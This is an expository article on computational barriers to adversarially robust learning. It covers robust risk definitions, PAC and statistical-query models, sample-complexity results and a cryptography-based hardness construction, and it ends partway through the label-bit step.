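# Computational barriers to adversarially robust learning

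## What does it mean to learn a classifier that withstands altered inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns one of several labels to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. Adversarially robust learning aims to produce classifiers whose answers stay correct when somebody deliberately makes small changes to the input. Theorists who study its computational barriers ask how much computing time this takes. They have built learning tasks in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but any fast algorithm that finds it would also break some widely trusted piece of cryptography.

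In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues made a small change to a photograph of a school bus, and a neural network labelled the new picture an ostrich. They coined the term "adversarial example" for such an input. Gourdeau (2023) reproduces the images in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) note in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that researchers first found these attacks in spam filtering and malware detection. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is doing much the same thing as someone who alters pixels. In both cases the attacker changes only the inputs that arrive after the classifier is trained. This is called evasion. Tampering with the training data, called poisoning, is a separate problem.

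### Two ways to count an error

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget $\rho$ is the largest change the attacker may make. For strings of bits, the natural measure of change is Hamming distance, the number of flipped bits. For images, stored as lists of pixel values, the usual measures are the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest change to any single value) and the $\ell_2$ norm (the Euclidean length of the whole change). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly treats the norm and the radius $\rho$ as part of the specification of robustness, because a classifier that tolerates a 1% change to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes ten pixels by a large amount.

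Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs, $c$ the true labelling, $h$ the classifier, and $B_\rho(x)$ the set of inputs within the budget of $x$. The ordinary risk of $h$ is the probability that it errs on a random input, $\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq c(x)]$. Its robust risk is the probability, over a random input $x$, that some input in $B_\rho(x)$ makes $h$ err. Robust risk is never smaller than ordinary risk, because $B_\rho(x)$ contains $x$ itself.

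One matter is still open, and the literature has settled it in two ways. When the attacker turns $x$ into $z$, which label should the classifier have given? Under the corrupted-input loss the right answer is the label of the original input:

$$R^C_\rho(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists z\in B_\rho(x): h(z)\neq c(x)\big].$$

Under the exact-in-the-ball loss it is the true label of the changed input:

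$$R^E_\rho(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists z\in B_\rho(x): h(z)\neq c(z)\big].$$

(Other authors call the first "constant-in-the-ball" and the second "error-region" risk.) The formulas differ by one letter, but they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite order. Take strings of three bits, and suppose that only 000 and 111 ever occur, equally often. The true label is the first bit. The attacker may flip one bit. Compare the true rule itself with a majority vote over the three bits:

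| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Corrupted-input risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit (the true rule) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Flipping the first bit of 000 gives 100. The majority vote still outputs 0, the label of the original string, so it is correct under the corrupted-input loss. But the true label of 100 is 1, so the same output is an error under the exact-in-the-ball loss. The first-bit rule outputs 1, which is an error under the first loss and correct under the second. Which loss is appropriate depends on what a flipped bit means. If someone sent one bit three times over a noisy line, the majority vote is the right rule. If the first bit records whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, then 100 describes a different patient and the majority vote is dangerous.

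The same problem arises without the odd distribution in this example. Gourdeau considers conjunctions, functions that output 1 only when $k$ particular bits are all 1, on uniformly random strings with a budget of one flip. The true conjunction has a corrupted-input risk of at least $(k+1)/2^k$ measured against itself, because the attacker succeeds whenever all $k$ bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. For $k=3$ that is half of all inputs. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of only $1/8$, so a learner that minimises this loss would choose the constant over the true conjunction. Parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, are worse, since every input is one flip away from the opposite label.

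The true labelling function always has zero exact-in-the-ball loss. However, this loss depends on the true labels of unlabelled points, so it cannot be computed from labelled examples alone. Even unlimited examples may not contain enough information to make it small. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a distribution in which the first two bits are always equal and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No number of examples reveals which. Flipping one of these bits makes the two candidates disagree, and any classifier must contradict one of them at the resulting point. Its robust risk is therefore at least $1/2$ against at least one candidate, even though its ordinary risk may be zero.

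The two losses are often equal. They coincide when the true label does not change within the budget, so that $c(z)=c(x)$ for every $z$ in $B_\rho(x)$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call this condition "truth proximity" in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Under the same condition, a third definition, which counts only changes in the classifier's prediction, is also equivalent if the classifier is right on every unaltered input. Photographs of boats and dogs plausibly satisfy truth proximity for small budgets, but handwritten digits may not. Gourdeau shows a 3 that a few strokes would turn into an 8.

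The condition is also why the choice of loss matters less in the study of computational barriers than one might fear. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, introduce the problem with the exact-in-the-ball formula but formally define their loss in the corrupted-input form, and Degwekar and colleagues do the same. A classifier with low corrupted-input risk can exist only if inputs with different labels mostly lie more than twice the budget apart, since otherwise a point halfway between two of them would need both labels. When they are that far apart, each nearby point can take the label of its original input, and the two losses coincide. Conjunctions under the uniform distribution have no such separation, so results there depend on the choice of loss.

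Both formulas depend on whether a bad $z$ exists, not on whether an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. Diochnos and colleagues note this distinction, which becomes important once the attacker's computing power is limited.

### Learning from random examples

The standard mathematical account of learning is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the definition given by Servedio (2025) in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the learner knows a class of possible labelling rules but not which rule $c$ in the class assigns the labels. It receives correctly labelled inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution $D$ and must output a classifier $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples, $h$ must have error at most $\varepsilon$ on a fresh input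 from $D$. The $\delta$ is necessary because the sample may be unrepresentative, and the $\varepsilon$ is necessary because rare inputs may never appear in the sample.

Robust learning keeps this set-up but replaces ordinary error with robust risk. Bubeck and colleagues note that ordinary learning is then the case where the perturbation budget is zero.

The model separates two costs. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples the learner needs, whatever its running time. Running time is the number of computational steps, and "efficient" means that it grows at most polynomially with the size $n$ of the input (and with $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$). The two can come apart enormously, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the class contains $N$ rules and the learner outputs any rule that fits all $m$ of its examples. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ fits them all by luck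 with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $N$ such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$, which falls to $\delta$ once

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The formula depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. There are $3^n$ conjunctions on $n$ bits, since each bit may be required to be 1, required to be 0, or ignored. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the formula gives a sample size of about 11,450 for choosing among about $5\times10^{47}$ rules. Trying the rules one at a time is infeasible, but for conjunctions a faster algorithm starts with every possible requirement, removes each one that some positive example violates, and outputs what remains. It needs only one pass through the data.

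Other classes have no such obvious shortcut, and the difficulty is in finding a rule that fits the examples. By the same formula, the number of examples needed is still small. It is only polynomial even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size.

How hard that search is can depend on what the learner may output. A proper learner must output a function from the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any efficiently computable function. Servedio's example is the class of formulas that join three conjunctions by "or". A proper learner for this class could decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ, which is a famously hard problem. To do this, one writes the network as labelled bit strings. Each point gives a positive string with a 0 only in that point's position, and each link gives a negative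 string with 0s in the positions of its two ends. A formula in the class fits these labels exactly when the colouring exists. An improper learner can avoid this problem because the formula can be rewritten as an "and" of three-way "or" clauses. The learner treats each of the at most $(2n)^3$ clauses as a new variable and runs the striking-out procedure from before. A hardness result for proper learners may therefore reflect the required output format more than the difficulty of learning. The strongest evidence against robust learning comes from results that rule out improper learners as well.

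### What "hard" means

The colouring argument is a reduction, a form of argument that recurs throughout the subject. It shows that a fast learner would solve a problem that people believe to be hard, so learning is hard if that problem is. Nobody knows how to remove this condition. If P were equal to NP, meaning roughly that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly it can also find one quickly, then a fast algorithm could find a rule that fits the data for any reasonable class, and the calculation above would turn that algorithm into a fast learner. An unconditional proof that such a class is hard to learn would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, which is still an open problem. The main alternative, as Bubeck and colleagues explain, is to prove hardness unconditionally but only against a restricted kind of algorithm. They do this for algorithms in the statistical query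 model, which work from approximate averages over the data.

Hardness is also asymptotic, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds as $n$ becomes large. Polynomial time is only a proxy for practicality. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is impractical at any size of interest, while one that takes $2^{n/1000}$ steps is easy to run at $n=5000$. Degwekar and colleagues warn that their classification by polynomial time is coarse.

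The colouring problem is hard in the worst case: if P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some networks. Learners face random data, and showing that improper learning is hard generally requires problems that are hard on average. Cryptography supplies such problems. It moved from the perfect secrecy of Claude Shannon's theory to secrecy against opponents with limited computing power. Moraitaki and Pulling (2026) trace this change in *Crypto Basics 1*, their notes on a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser.

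The basic object in cryptography is the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on average. Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Degwekar and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions a minimal assumption in cryptography, and most of the field depends on it. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. An algorithm with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every seed, because a generator that turns $n$ bits into $2n$ can output at most a fraction $2^{-n}$ of all strings of length $2n$. Lecture notes from the University of New Mexico state the key theorem that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

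A trapdoor is secret information that makes an otherwise hard computation easy. In the RSA cryptosystem, anyone can cube a number modulo $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are suitable large primes, but recovering the original number appears infeasible without knowing $p$ and $q$. A digital signature similarly relies on a secret key. The key's holder uses it to attach a short string to a message. Anyone can verify the string with the matching public key, but no efficient forger can produce a valid string for a new message.

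Error-correcting codes belong on the list although they involve no secrets and no unproven assumptions. A code encodes a message redundantly so that it can be recovered after some symbols have been altered. The simplest code repeats a bit three times and decodes by taking the majority, which is why the majority vote was robust in the example of 000 and 111. Degwekar and colleagues cite far better codes that decode quickly and survive the alteration of almost a quarter of the symbols, wherever the attacker places the changes.

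The last tool, the pseudorandom function, shows how cryptography makes learning hard. It is a family of functions, one for each secret key, such that no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish a random member of the family from a table filled in by coin flips, even if it can request values at inputs of its choice. With 100-bit keys the family has $2^{100}$ members, and by the formula for $m$, about 7,400 examples suffice to learn one of them to within one per cent error. But an efficient learner that did this could be trained on an unknown function and tested on a few fresh inputs. Its predictions would be nearly all right if the function came from the family and right about half the time if it came from coin flips, so the test would distinguish the two and contradict the definition. Valiant made this observation in his 1984 paper, and one-way functions are enough to build such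 families. So if one-way functions exist, there are rules that a few thousand examples are enough to determine approximately, but that no efficient learner, proper or improper, can find.

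## Is the obstacle a lack of data?

A pseudorandom function defeats every efficient learner even when nobody alters the inputs. When a classifier errs only on altered inputs, computation is one suspect among several. Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations for the vulnerability of all known classifiers. Degwekar and colleagues credit a fifth to a follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, and they arrange the five as follows:

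1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but no efficient procedure can compute its answers.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too many examples.
4. An efficient robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples identifies it, but no efficient learner can find it.
5. An efficient learner exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

Whether any robust classifier exists depends on the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) modelled images as the output of a generator that takes in a random Gaussian vector of length about $\sqrt d$, and proved that no classifier can tolerate changes of constant length to that vector. Bubeck and colleagues answer that people recognise pictures robustly, if not perfectly, so a realistic generator must turn a small change in the vector into a large change in the picture. People also recognise pictures quickly,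 and Degwekar and colleagues take this as a sign that efficient robust classifiers exist for such tasks.

If data were the obstacle, the remedy would be simple, though expensive.

### A task in which robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The cloud with label $+1$ is centred at a hidden vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$, and the cloud with label $-1$ is centred at $-\theta$. Each example is $y\theta$, for a random label $y$, plus independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. In high dimensions, this is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, which has size about 1. The attacker may move each coordinate by at most $\rho$, and the loss is the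 corrupted-input loss.

One example is enough for ordinary learning. The learner sets $w=yx$ and labels a new point by the sign of its inner product with $w$. The signal contributes $\|\theta\|^2=d$ to that product, while the two noise vectors contribute about $\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$. For small $c$ the signal term is larger than the noise term, and the error is at most 1%.

The attacker can lower the inner product by $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $w$. Those coordinates are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the sum is about $\sigma d=c\,d^{5/4}$. For constant $\rho$ and large $d$, the reduction is therefore larger than the signal, which is about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in $w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$ per coordinate, and the reduction drops below $d$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $\rho^2\sigma^2=c^2\rho^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that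 a number of examples of this order is enough for budgets up to $1/4$, and that no learner, whatever its running time, can succeed with fewer than order $\rho^2\sqrt d/\log d$. Below that number the expected robust error is almost $1/2$, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The attack in their proof shifts all points of a class by one fixed vector, so the attacker need not adapt to the classifier.

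They found a similar pattern in real images. They used adversarial training, which means training on altered versions of the examples, to fit a network to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. The network fitted the altered training images fully but got only 47% of altered test images right, against about 87% of unaltered ones. This result is consistent with a shortage of data but doesn't prove one, because another algorithm might have generalised better from the same photographs.

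The size of the gap also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, as in the nearly black-and-white digits of the MNIST data set. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a learner that first rounds each coordinate to $\pm1$ needs no more than it would without the robustness requirement, since rounding erases small changes. Even in the Gaussian task, the extra examples need not be labelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones yield a robust classifier. Intuitively, the unlabelled points reveal the line through the two centres, and the one label shows which centre belongs to which class.

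### Trying every candidate

The gap in the Gaussian task is only polynomial. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be much worse in a broad range of tasks. In their set-up, each label has its own distribution of inputs, and the pair of distributions belongs to a known family. A finite list $F$ contains, for every pair in the family, a classifier with robust risk at most $\delta$ on each label. (Here $\delta$ is a risk, not the failure probability in the PAC definition.) The learner receives $n$ examples of each label and should output a classifier with robust risk at most $\delta+\delta'$.

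The learner tries every candidate. For each label, it computes the fraction of examples that an attacker could make the candidate misclassify, and it scores the candidate by the larger of the two fractions. It then outputs a candidate with the lowest score.

To see why this works, call a candidate bad if its robust risk exceeds $\delta+\delta'$ on some label. For a fixed candidate, the examples of that label behave like independent tosses of a biased coin. The Chernoff bound, which limits how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, then shows that a bad candidate scores $\delta+\delta'/2$ or less with probability at most $e^{-n\delta'^2/(8(\delta+\delta'))}$. The good classifier scores more than $\delta+\delta'/2$ with at most twice that probability, since it could do so on either label. If none of these accidents happens, the good classifier beats every bad one. Adding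 up the probabilities over the whole list, the learner fails with probability at most $\eta$ once

$$n=\frac{8(\delta+\delta')}{\delta'^2}\,\ln\frac{|F|+1}{\eta}.$$

The formula does not include the perturbation budget, so a stronger attacker does not change the number of examples needed to recognise a good candidate, though it may make one harder to find.

With $2^{100}$ candidates, $\delta=\delta'=0.05$, and a failure probability of one third, as in Bubeck and colleagues, the formula gives about 22,500 examples of each label. Their own proof has a 4 where the formula has an 8, because it leaves the constant of the Chernoff bound implicit. Using the 4 gives roughly 11,000. In either case the data would fit on a phone. But testing all the candidates, about $10^{30}$ of them, would take some 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Testing even one candidate can be infeasible. If the inputs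 are strings of 1,000 bits and the attacker may flip ten, each example has more than $10^{23}$ altered versions.

Without an attacker, polynomially many examples are enough to learn circuits of polynomial size, which include every efficient classifier on strings of bits. By the new formula, the same holds with an attacker. So whenever an efficient robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed can be large but never exponential. This argument fails for the exact-in-the-ball loss, under which Gourdeau and colleagues prove that even conjunctions can require exponentially many examples.

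Many natural families are infinite, for example all pairs of Gaussians. Bubeck and colleagues handle them with covering numbers. The idea is to choose finitely many representative distributions such that every member of the family is close to one of them, and then to run the same search over classifiers for the representatives. The logarithm of the number of representatives replaces $\ln|F|$. Two kinds of closeness are good enough:

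- If two distributions differ only in where they put a fraction $\delta'$ of their probability, a classifier's robust risk differs by at most $\delta'$ between them.
- If one distribution arises from the other by moving every point a distance of at most $\rho'$, a classifier that tolerates a budget of $\rho$ on one tolerates $\rho-\rho'$ on the other.

They apply this to data that a neural network could generate from Gaussian noise. If the network has $m$ weights of size at most $B$, $\ell$ layers, and at most $d$ units in each layer, then the logarithm of the covering number is $O(m\ell\log(dB/\delta))$. The number of examples needed therefore grows about linearly with the number of weights.

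Theorists would call that few examples, but an engineer may not. With a million weights, ten layers, $d=3{,}072$, $B=1$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound comes to about 35 billion examples of each label at the accuracy used above. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in all. The bound is an upper limit, and far fewer examples may be enough. It shows that the amount of data needed is not exponential, but it is too loose to show that today's image classifiers have enough.

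### Learning without knowing the distribution

Schmidt and colleagues fix the shape of the data, and Bubeck and colleagues give the learner a family of distributions. In the PAC model, the learner knows only a class of classifiers and must cope with every distribution. The size of the class is then measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $v$, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. A class of $N$ classifiers has VC dimension at most $\log_2N$, and many infinite classes have a finite one. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a proper learner succeeds by picking any member that fits the data.

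In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) use the corrupted-input loss and let the attacker replace each input with any member of an arbitrary set assigned to that input. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even with unlimited examples.

The construction starts with $3m$ inputs, all labeled $+1$, whose surrounding balls do not overlap. Each classifier outputs $+1$ everywhere except at $m$ weak spots, one in the ball of each of $m$ different inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak spot. The VC dimension is 1, because if some classifier outputs $-1$ on two points, no other classifier outputs $-1$ on just one of them. The data are distributed evenly over $2m$ of the inputs, chosen so that some classifier has no weak spot near any of them. That classifier has zero robust risk.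 A proper learner with $m$ examples sees at most $m$ of these inputs and must output a classifier with $m$ weak spots. Its best option is to place them near inputs it has not seen, at least half of which are among the $2m$. On average, at least $m/2$ of the $2m$ inputs are then vulnerable, so the expected robust risk is at least $1/4$. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every $m$ into a single class, so no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

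An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers in the class. No two of them share a weak spot, so the vote has none. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension and every such attacker, some improper learner works. Their bound on the number of examples is roughly $v\cdot v^*$, where the dual VC dimension $v^*$ is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged. Since $v^*$ can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, the bound is sometimes exponential in $v$.

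The exponential remained until August 2026, when Montasser (2026) removed it in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. His learner uses robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), which finds the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training data. Adversarial training is a practical approximation to robust ERM. The learner draws many random resamples of the training data, runs robust ERM on each, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers. However much data it has, a single run may produce a classifier that an attacker can fool on a constant fraction of inputs. But different classifiers tend to be fooled by different alterations, and to fool the vote the attacker needs one altered input that fools most of them at once. If some member of the class has zero robust risk, a sample of order $v/\varepsilon$ brings the robust risk of the vote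 down to $\varepsilon$.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the same bound a few weeks later in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, with a different and very short proof. Their learner runs robust ERM on every subset of its $m$ examples and takes the majority vote. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which the vote built without the example is wrong on some altered version of it. For each of these examples, at least half of the subsets that omit it produce a classifier that makes this error. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a classifier that errs on $q/5$ or more of these $q$ altered inputs. Because the class has VC dimension $v$, its members can produce only about $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of error on these inputs, so at least a fraction of about $(eq/v)^{-v}$ of those subsets produce the same pattern. Robust ERM is never wrong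 on an altered version of an example it was trained on, so all subsets with that pattern must omit the same $q/5$ examples. At most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of all subsets do so, which is large enough only if $q\le60v$. A fresh example has the same distribution as a left-out one, so the expected robust risk is at most about $60v/m$.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover the case in which no member of the class is perfectly robust. They show that order $v/\varepsilon^2$ examples bring the learner within $\varepsilon$ of the best member, while Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Both of Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates match those for ordinary learning up to constants. No learner can improve on them for all attackers, because one possible attacker changes nothing, and the task is then ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning,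 up to constants, when the learner must handle every distribution.

This is consistent with the Gaussian task. Learning a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions takes order $d$ examples for the worst distribution, with or without an attacker. The two Gaussian clouds are an easier case, where an ordinary learner needs one example and a robust learner needs about $\sqrt d$, both well below $d$.

Learning can still be slow. The version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner that uses every subset runs robust ERM $2^m$ times. A random selection of subsets is enough, but the learners in both papers then need a number of runs that grows with $v^*$. This number is modest for linear classifiers, where $v^*$ equals $v$, but large for some other classes. Montasser proves that a learner with access to the class only through robust ERM can fail with fewer than $v^*$ runs, no matter how many examples it has. At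 $v=20$, such a learner can need about two million runs, whereas three runs of ordinary ERM give an optimal ordinary learner.

Most of the computation usually happens inside each run. Montasser notes that if robust ERM is efficient for a class, his learner can efficiently learn that class when one of its members is perfectly robust. Robust ERM cannot be efficient for polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions exist, but that class is already hard to learn without an attacker. It remains to be seen whether small changes to the inputs can make an easy learning task intractable.

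## Can robust learning be easy in examples but hard in computation?

Requiring robustness to small input changes can make an easy learning task intractable, at least for a broad family of algorithms. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which each input is a list of $d$ real numbers with one of two labels, and the attacker may move an input a short Euclidean distance. Without an attack, a linear classifier separates the labels perfectly, and learners find it quickly. A number of examples proportional to $d$ is also enough to identify a robust classifier, but any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to find one. The proof is unconditional but covers only algorithms of this kind.

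### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model to help design learners that tolerate mislabelled data. An SQ learner chooses a function $h$ that turns each input into a number between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of $h$ over the inputs of each label, without showing the learner any examples. Each answer may be wrong by up to $\tau$, the precision of the query. Anyone with real data can simulate the oracle by averaging $h$ over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples.

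Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, fits this model. Each step adjusts the classifier's parameters along the gradient of the average loss. That gradient is the average of the gradients on individual examples, so each of its coordinates takes one statistical query. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) point this out in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*. They list many other methods that need only averages, including k-means clustering, principal component analysis and simulated annealing. The only exception they knew of was Gaussian elimination for solving linear equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo 2.

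Parity functions show how much this exception matters. The label is the sum of certain bits modulo 2, so each labelled example is a linear equation in $n$ unknowns that record which bits count. Gaussian elimination finds them from slightly more than $n$ examples, but an SQ learner needs exponentially many queries to learn parities. On uniformly random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated, so no function $h$ can have a correlation above $\tau$ with more than $1/\tau^2$ of them. The oracle can therefore return the average of $h$ over all inputs, which rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ of the $2^n$ candidates. With $n=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, each query eliminates at most a million parities out of about $10^{30}$.

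Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which does not quite fit the statistical query model because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove that stochastic gradient descent is no stronger than statistical queries when the batch is large compared with the rounding error of the arithmetic. When the batch is small, such as fewer than 128 examples at ten bits of precision, it can imitate any learner that uses individual examples. However, the imitation needs a network built to carry out a particular algorithm, so it helps only if somebody already has an algorithm for the hard task.

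### Separate points with Gaussian moments

The construction starts with two distributions on the real line, $A$ and $B$. They sit on different points, so a single number is enough to tell which of them produced it. But they share many moments with the standard Gaussian. (The $j$-th moment is the average of $x^j$.) If the first $M$ moments of two distributions agree, every polynomial of degree at most $M$ has the same average under both. A small case shows that this is possible:

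| Distribution | Points and probabilities | 2nd moment | 4th moment | 6th moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | whole line | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| $A$ | $\pm1$ (1/2 each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ | 0 (2/3), $\pm\sqrt3$ (1/6 each) | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All the odd moments are zero, so $A$ matches the Gaussian up to the third moment and $B$ matches it up to the fifth, although $A$ and $B$ have no point in common.

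The points are the roots of Hermite polynomials. For each degree $m$, the Hermite polynomial $H_m$ is defined by the property that its product with any polynomial of lower degree has average zero under the Gaussian. The table uses $H_2=t^2-1$ and $H_3=t^3-3t$. $H_m$ has $m$ distinct real roots, and suitable probabilities on them match the first $2m-1$ moments of the Gaussian. Any polynomial $p$ of degree at most $2m-1$ can be written as $p=qH_m+r$, with $q$ and $r$ of degree below $m$. The average of $qH_m$ is zero under the Gaussian by definition, and zero on the roots because $H_m$ vanishes there. The $m$ probabilities can then be chosen so that the average of every such $r$ agrees as well.

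Bubeck and colleagues put $A$ on the roots of $H_m$ and $B$ on the roots of $H_{m+1}$. Every root of one is at least order $1/\sqrt m$ away from every root of the other. They then shrink the points slightly, so that the moments still match after the next step, and blur each point into a Gaussian bump of width $1/m$. The bumps are much narrower than the gaps, so the probability that a number drawn from $A$ lands near a point of $B$ is exponentially small in $m$.

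### A hidden subspace

On a line, a histogram is enough to tell $A$ from $B$. To hide the difference, the construction uses $k$ perpendicular directions in $d$-dimensional space. An input's coordinates along these directions are independent draws from $A$ if its label is 0 and from $B$ if its label is 1. Along every other direction, both labels have ordinary Gaussian coordinates. When $k=1$, each label's inputs form a stack of thin parallel sheets, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues called "Gaussian pancakes" in *Continuous LWE* (2020), and the sheets of the two labels alternate. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had used this one-directional version in 2017 to prove that other statistical problems are hard.

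Someone who knows the $k$ hidden directions can classify robustly by checking whether each hidden coordinate is closer to $A$ or $B$ and taking a majority vote. To overturn the vote, an attacker has to move a constant fraction of the $k$ coordinates by order $1/\sqrt m$ each, which by Pythagoras takes a total distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. With a single direction, a move of order $1/\sqrt m$ would be enough, and $m$ must be large for the proof to work, so Bubeck and colleagues needed many hidden directions.

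A learner who does not know the directions can find them from few examples by a long search. The construction picks the subspace from an exponentially long list of subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. The logarithm of the list's length is at most of order $d$, so by the sample theorem for finite lists, a learner that tests every entry needs only order $d$ examples. The obvious shortcut is to measure a moment in which the data differ from a Gaussian. For one hidden direction, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, say this takes roughly $d^{M+1}$ examples and steps when the first $M$ moments match those of a Gaussian. With $d=100$ and $M=19$, $d^{M+1}$ is $10^{40}$.

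### Why almost every query returns the Gaussian answer

Suppose the oracle answers every query $h$ with the average of $h$ under a plain $d$-dimensional Gaussian. These answers contain no information about the hidden subspace. An answer is valid if it lies within $\tau$ of the true average, so we need to bound the number of subspaces on the list for which the answer to a given query is invalid.

Let $G$ be the Gaussian density, let $P_U$ be the density of the label-0 inputs when the hidden subspace is $U$, and let $f_U=P_U/G-1$. The true average of $h$ then differs from the Gaussian one by $\mathbb E_G[h f_U]$. Write $\beta$ for the largest value of $\mathbb E_G[f_U^2]$ and $\kappa$ for the largest value of $\mathbb E_G[f_Uf_V]$ over different subspaces $U$ and $V$. If the true average is too high by more than $\tau$ for $s$ of the subspaces, then adding up these $s$ differences and applying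 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$s\tau<\mathbb E_G\Big[h\sum_U f_U\Big]\le\sqrt{s\beta+s^2\kappa},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s<\frac{\beta}{\tau^2-\kappa}.$$

The same bound holds for averages that are too low, and both bounds also hold for label 1, so one query rules out at most $4\beta/(\tau^2-\kappa)$ subspaces. If $\kappa$ is well below $\tau^2$ and the list of subspaces is long enough, the learner needs exponentially many queries.

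The matched moments make $\kappa$ tiny. With one hidden direction, let $c$ be the inner product of two candidate directions. Expanding $f_U$ and $f_V$ in Hermite polynomials multiplies the term of degree $j$ by $c^j$, and every term up to degree $M$ vanishes because the moments match. Hence $\kappa\le|c|^{M+1}\beta$. In 10,000 dimensions, ten billion random directions will almost certainly include no two whose inner product exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. If 19 moments match, $\kappa$ is at most $10^{-20}\beta$ for these directions. The expansion is less simple for larger $k$, so Bubeck and colleagues use a longer argument based on Taylor series. They obtain $\beta\le m^{O(k)}$ and $\kappa\le m^{O(k)}d^{-\Omega(m)}$.

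The learner cannot succeed by a lucky guess either. Its final classifier maps inputs to 0 or 1, so we can treat it as one more query. For nearly every subspace on the list, the classifier outputs 1 on almost the same fraction of label-0 inputs as of label-1 inputs, so it does about as well as a coin flip.

### The label bit

The task so far is hard even for a learner that only has to classify unaltered inputs. Bubeck and colleagues turn it into a task about robustness by adding a label bit, an extra coordinate that equals 0 for label 0 and a small positive number $b$ for label 1. The label bit makes ordinary learning trivial, because a classifier can compare it with $b/2$ and ignore the other coordinates.

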